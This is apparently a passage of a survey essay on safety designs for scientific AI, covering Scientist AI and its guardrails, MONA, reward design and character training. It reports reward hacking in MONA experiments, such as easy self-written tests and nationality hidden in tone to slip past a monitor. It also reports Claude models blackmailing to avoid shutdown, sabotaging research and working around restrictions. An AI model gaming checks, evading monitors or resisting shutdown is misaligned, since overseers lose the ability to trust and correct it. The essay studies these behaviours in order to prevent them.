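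How much ability the AI loses depends on the subject. Predicting how proteins fold requires no psychology, and Hubinger expected such work to be enormously valuable. But a STEM AI couldn't plan a clinical trial that accounts for patients forgetting their pills. It also couldn't help make other AI systems safe for people, so it might speed up the development of dangerous technology without speeding up the development of safeguards.

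Present language models are almost the opposite of this design. They learn first from human writing, which is full of persuasion and lies, and they have to work out what a user means before they can answer. Even mathematicians writing papers have reputations to defend. Minimo, which learned from axioms alone, is much closer to STEM AI, but it proved only simple statements. By contrast, Claude, which Alpöge used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, is a general language model.

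Developers might instead try to remove knowledge from a general model. In July 2026 Anthropic described a way to store dual-use knowledge, which has both harmless and harmful applications, in separate modules that developers can switch off. Knowledge of people would probably be much harder to isolate, because nearly all the text used to train a language model contains some.

### Prediction without a goal

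A system could also know a great deal about people without having any goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates probabilities but does not act. One component generates theories, and another uses them to answer questions. A researcher could ask how likely a drug is to work and get a probability with the reasons for it.

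The mathematics came in July 2026, when Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Predictor, $Q$, takes a statement $y$ and some context $x$ and estimates the probability that $y$ is true:

$$Q(y\mid x)\approx P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$$

Here $P_0$ is the prior, which gives the probabilities before any evidence, and $D_n$ is a fixed data set with $n$ items. The right-hand side is the posterior, or what an ideal reasoner with that prior would believe after seeing all the data. Training minimises a measure of the gap between the two sides by removing inconsistencies, such as giving a statement a probability of 70% and its negation 50%. For harder questions, a second model called the Explainer generates intermediate statements for the Predictor to assess. For example, a proof sketch can justify much more confidence in a conjecture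 than a direct guess would.

Scientist AI's data would also differ in form from an ordinary language model's. An ordinary model that reads many advertisements for a useless drug learns to write more of them. Scientist AI's data would record only that a company claimed the drug works, and the Predictor would have to judge whether it does. Suppose 10% of drugs work, and companies make this claim about 90% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that don't. The claim then raises the probability that a drug works only from 10% to 14%. If the drug also passes a trial that detects 80% of working drugs and has a 5% false positive rate, the probability rises to 73%.

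Training never uses the effects of a published prediction as a reward, a condition that Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. Suppose a system forecasts that a bank will fail, and frightened customers cause the failure by withdrawing their money. A system rewarded whenever its published forecasts came true could learn to make such forecasts. The Predictor learns from a fixed data set, so it gets no such reward.

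#### A check on other agents

Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Predictor as a guardrail for systems that do act. Before an agent acts, the guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm with the odds if the agent does nothing, and blocks the action if the logarithm of the odds is higher by more than a threshold $\alpha$. The table gives two invented cases with $\alpha=1$, which allows the odds to rise by a factor of about 2.7.

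| Chance of harm without the action | Chance of harm with it | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.31 | Block |
| 20% | 35% | 0.77 | Allow |

The allowed action adds far more expected harm than the blocked one, so a designer would also want a limit on the absolute increase, or a much lower threshold in situations that are already dangerous.

*AI Safety* (September 2026) places the Predictor within a larger system of safeguards. If an agent proposes to install a software patch, for example, the Predictor forecasts the consequences, and the system compares them with preset safety limits. Other controls, at least partly independent of the Predictor, also check the action. This is sensible because a guardrail built only on the Predictor would fail whenever the Predictor did.

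#### Who chooses the experiments?

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that probabilities are enough to design experiments, without a reinforcement-learning agent. They were answering the objection that scientists have to act, by choosing experiments, running them and changing course when the results surprise them. The Predictor would only answer queries about what each possible experiment would show under each theory. A short program could send those queries, calculate the expected information gain and recommend the best experiment.

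This answers the objection about ability better than the worry about safety. If the program also runs the experiments it recommends and repeats the process, the whole system is a knowledge-seeking agent, even though the Predictor is not. It would have the same reason as any other such agent to cause a famine to test a theory about famines, and the guardrail or a human supervisor would have to stop it. The 2026 paper acknowledges that its guarantees do not prevent people from building the Predictor into an agent. The advantage is that the goal-pursuing part would be ordinary code that people can read and limit, rather than something hidden in a network's weights.

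Removing the goal may still reduce ability. Faraday learned to run experiments by attempting them and being graded on the outcome. The Predictor would have to learn the same skills from records of experiments. The 2026 paper contains theorems but no trained system to compare with Faraday. It also specifies what the data-preparation program must achieve, but gives no finished method for achieving it.

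The main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To get a harmful plan past the guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training rewards that pattern. If a disaster required 30 particular underestimates, each with an independent 10% chance, the probability of all 30 would be $10^{-30}$. But errors often have a common cause. A Predictor whose concept of harm left out some group of victims could make all 30 mistakes at once. The theorem therefore assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare to begin with and that training doesn't favour them by accident, so the argument is only as strong as those assumptions. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse.

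### Approval in place of results

A designer who wants an agent that acts can still limit how far ahead training teaches it to plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), all of them at Google DeepMind, do this in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. At step $t$, it favours the action $a$ that maximises

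$$r(s_t,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>t}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

whereas MONA favours the action that maximises

$$r^I(s_t,a)+r^A(s_t,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can look as far ahead as they like, but must judge the plan without seeing how it turned out. The agent can therefore learn long plans, provided each step makes sense to the overseer.

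MONA targets reward hacks that need several steps, where an early action sets up a later one. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on three tasks. In one, a Gemini model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivially easy tests, then poor code that passed them. With the same rewards, the model trained with MONA scored lower in training but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests, because the reward for passing never reached the step at which the model wrote its own tests.

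In another task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject it. In the artificial data, the correct decision always matched nationality and matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the monitor, yet its decisions still depended on nationality, which it had learned to convey through tone. For a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary called the finances healthy if the teacher was Welsh but warned about "extremely low" disposable income if the teacher was English. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

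The third task was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Each box pushed into the hole earned 1 point, each move subtracted 0.01, and the game ended when the camera detected a box going in. Suppose that pushing one box in without blocking the camera takes 10 moves, and that blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in takes 25. The first earns 0.90 and the second earns 1.75, so an agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera. MONA's agent did not, because blocking the camera earned nothing immediately and the overseer's approval favoured moving a box towards the hole.

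#### What the overseer must recognise

The approval has to come from judgement rather than results. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues passed each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and used the quality of the resulting decision as the approval. The trained model again learned the hack of signalling nationality through tone.

MONA also cannot prevent a hack that takes only one step. For example, in the programming task, the model could write code that lists the expected test answers. A human overseer may also approve an action because the agent described it persuasively. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

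An overseer could grade an experimental plan before anyone runs it. The agent would then gain nothing by choosing a weak control to get an impressive result later. But if the write-up is a separate step with its own reward, the agent could still invent results there. The overseer might also judge plans poorly, as the models did with research proposals in Baig and colleagues' test. Because results can't affect the approval of individual steps, the agent would inherit the overseer's mistakes about which experiments are worth doing.

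The agent would also tend to miss good ideas that nobody else understands. When DeepMind's AlphaGo played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, experts at first took it for a blunder. An overseer would have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback and don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. The drawback is hardest to justify in formal mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm at the end that a strange step was valid. It is easier to accept in experimental science, where a strange plan may score highly because of either a new effect or a fault in the scoring.

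### Designing a reward that includes people

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that learns as the brain does, thinks researchers have neglected the reward function. It is a tiny part of the program but has a huge effect. If a program learns to win at Othello, reversing its reward will make it learn to lose just as skilfully. By his estimate, a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. He has called for a new field of reward function design and suggests starting with the human brain, whose innate rewards produce compassion and respect for rules at least some of the time.

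Byrnes worries mainly about rewards that depend only on what an agent visibly does. A penalty for lying then applies only to lies that somebody catches, so the agent may learn to avoid getting caught. Most people would feel bad about hurting distant strangers even if nobody could ever find out. He hypothesises that the brain learns to recognise other people's suffering when they are present and pauses this learning when they are absent, so people don't unlearn compassion from the many times an unseen victim fails to complain. An AI equivalent would need a reward that depends partly on what the system is thinking.

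Curiosity is already a reward of this kind, since it depends on what the agent expects and learns, but that doesn't make it safe. Byrnes argues that a powerful reinforcement-learning agent with the wrong reward would be callously indifferent to whether people live or die, and curiosity gives an agent no reason to care about people except as sources of information. He sees curiosity as one of many ingredients for designers to consider, including some that nobody has invented yet.

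Byrnes has also sketched an agent that judges how a plan proceeds as well as where it ends. In mathematics, the agent would rate each plan on whether it leads to a proof and on whether people remain in control throughout. Rating only final outcomes can't capture the second condition, because an agent could seize control for ten years, find the proof and then hand control back. The sketch still needs a reliable way to identify the concept "people remain in control" among those a network has learned, and a way to give that concept enough weight that a better chance of a proof can't override it.

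Readers of Byrnes's proposal suggested several shortcuts. One was to search for good reward functions in simulated societies of agents. Byrnes replied that a search doesn't help if every reward function it covers is dangerous, and that agents raised this way might feel compassion for each other but not for humans. Another reader asked about methods that use people's behaviour to infer what they want. Byrnes doubted that these would solve the problem of finding the concepts for a person and a person's wishes in the agent's world model.

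A third reader pointed to mathematical ways to alter a goal so that the agent has no incentive to resist shutdown or fool a monitor. The reader acknowledged that the evidence came from toy models and that the shutdown method works only if the agent actually tries to maximise its reward, which Turner's argument gives reason to doubt. Byrnes objected that such proposals describe a desirable motivation without saying how to compute it. Anyone who could write the motivation perfectly as code could put it directly into the agent's planner and would not need a reward.

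That reply also shows that his own programme is far from complete, since he has not yet produced a reward function that would make an AI compassionate. His argument applies most directly to agents that learn nearly everything from rewards. He extends it to future language models only if most of their ability comes from reinforcement learning rather than human text.

### Teaching reasons and character

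Developers can leave the scientific reward unchanged and try to give the language model a character that limits what it will do to earn it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's experience with this approach. In tests that used fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime.

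| Extra training | Words or parts of words | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone did little to reduce misconduct, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped much more. The advice data worked with the least text, although the AI in those examples only advised a user and never faced the choice itself. The reasoning also had to be good. Misconduct was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why).

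Training on the advice data also improved behaviour on a broader automated audit, but training on good behaviour in test-like dilemmas did not. In separate experiments, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail.

This is encouraging for a scientific agent, because nobody can list every opportunity for misconduct it will meet in a laboratory. The gains also lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas a scientific agent's would reward results. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating, and a model that learns to cheat can also begin to misbehave in other ways. When Anthropic had AI agents develop alignment training in August 2026, it did not test whether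 the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Good behaviour also seemed to depend on the setting. In a test involving the sabotage of cancer research, the original Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even after the constitution training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

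Lindsey (December 2026) was more pessimistic, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, since their first attempt also generalised poorly. Their later success shows that some training data can improve behaviour in quite different situations, while Lindsey describes what usually happens. Anthropic has used the newer methods on every main model since Claude Opus 4.5, but Claude still worked around restrictions on real websites in 2026.

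It is also becoming harder to tell whether such training has changed a model's reasons or only its answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A research agent could explain its values well when asked and still choose experiments for reasons it never writes down. The interpretability team is therefore working on ways to detect misconduct from the model's internal activity.
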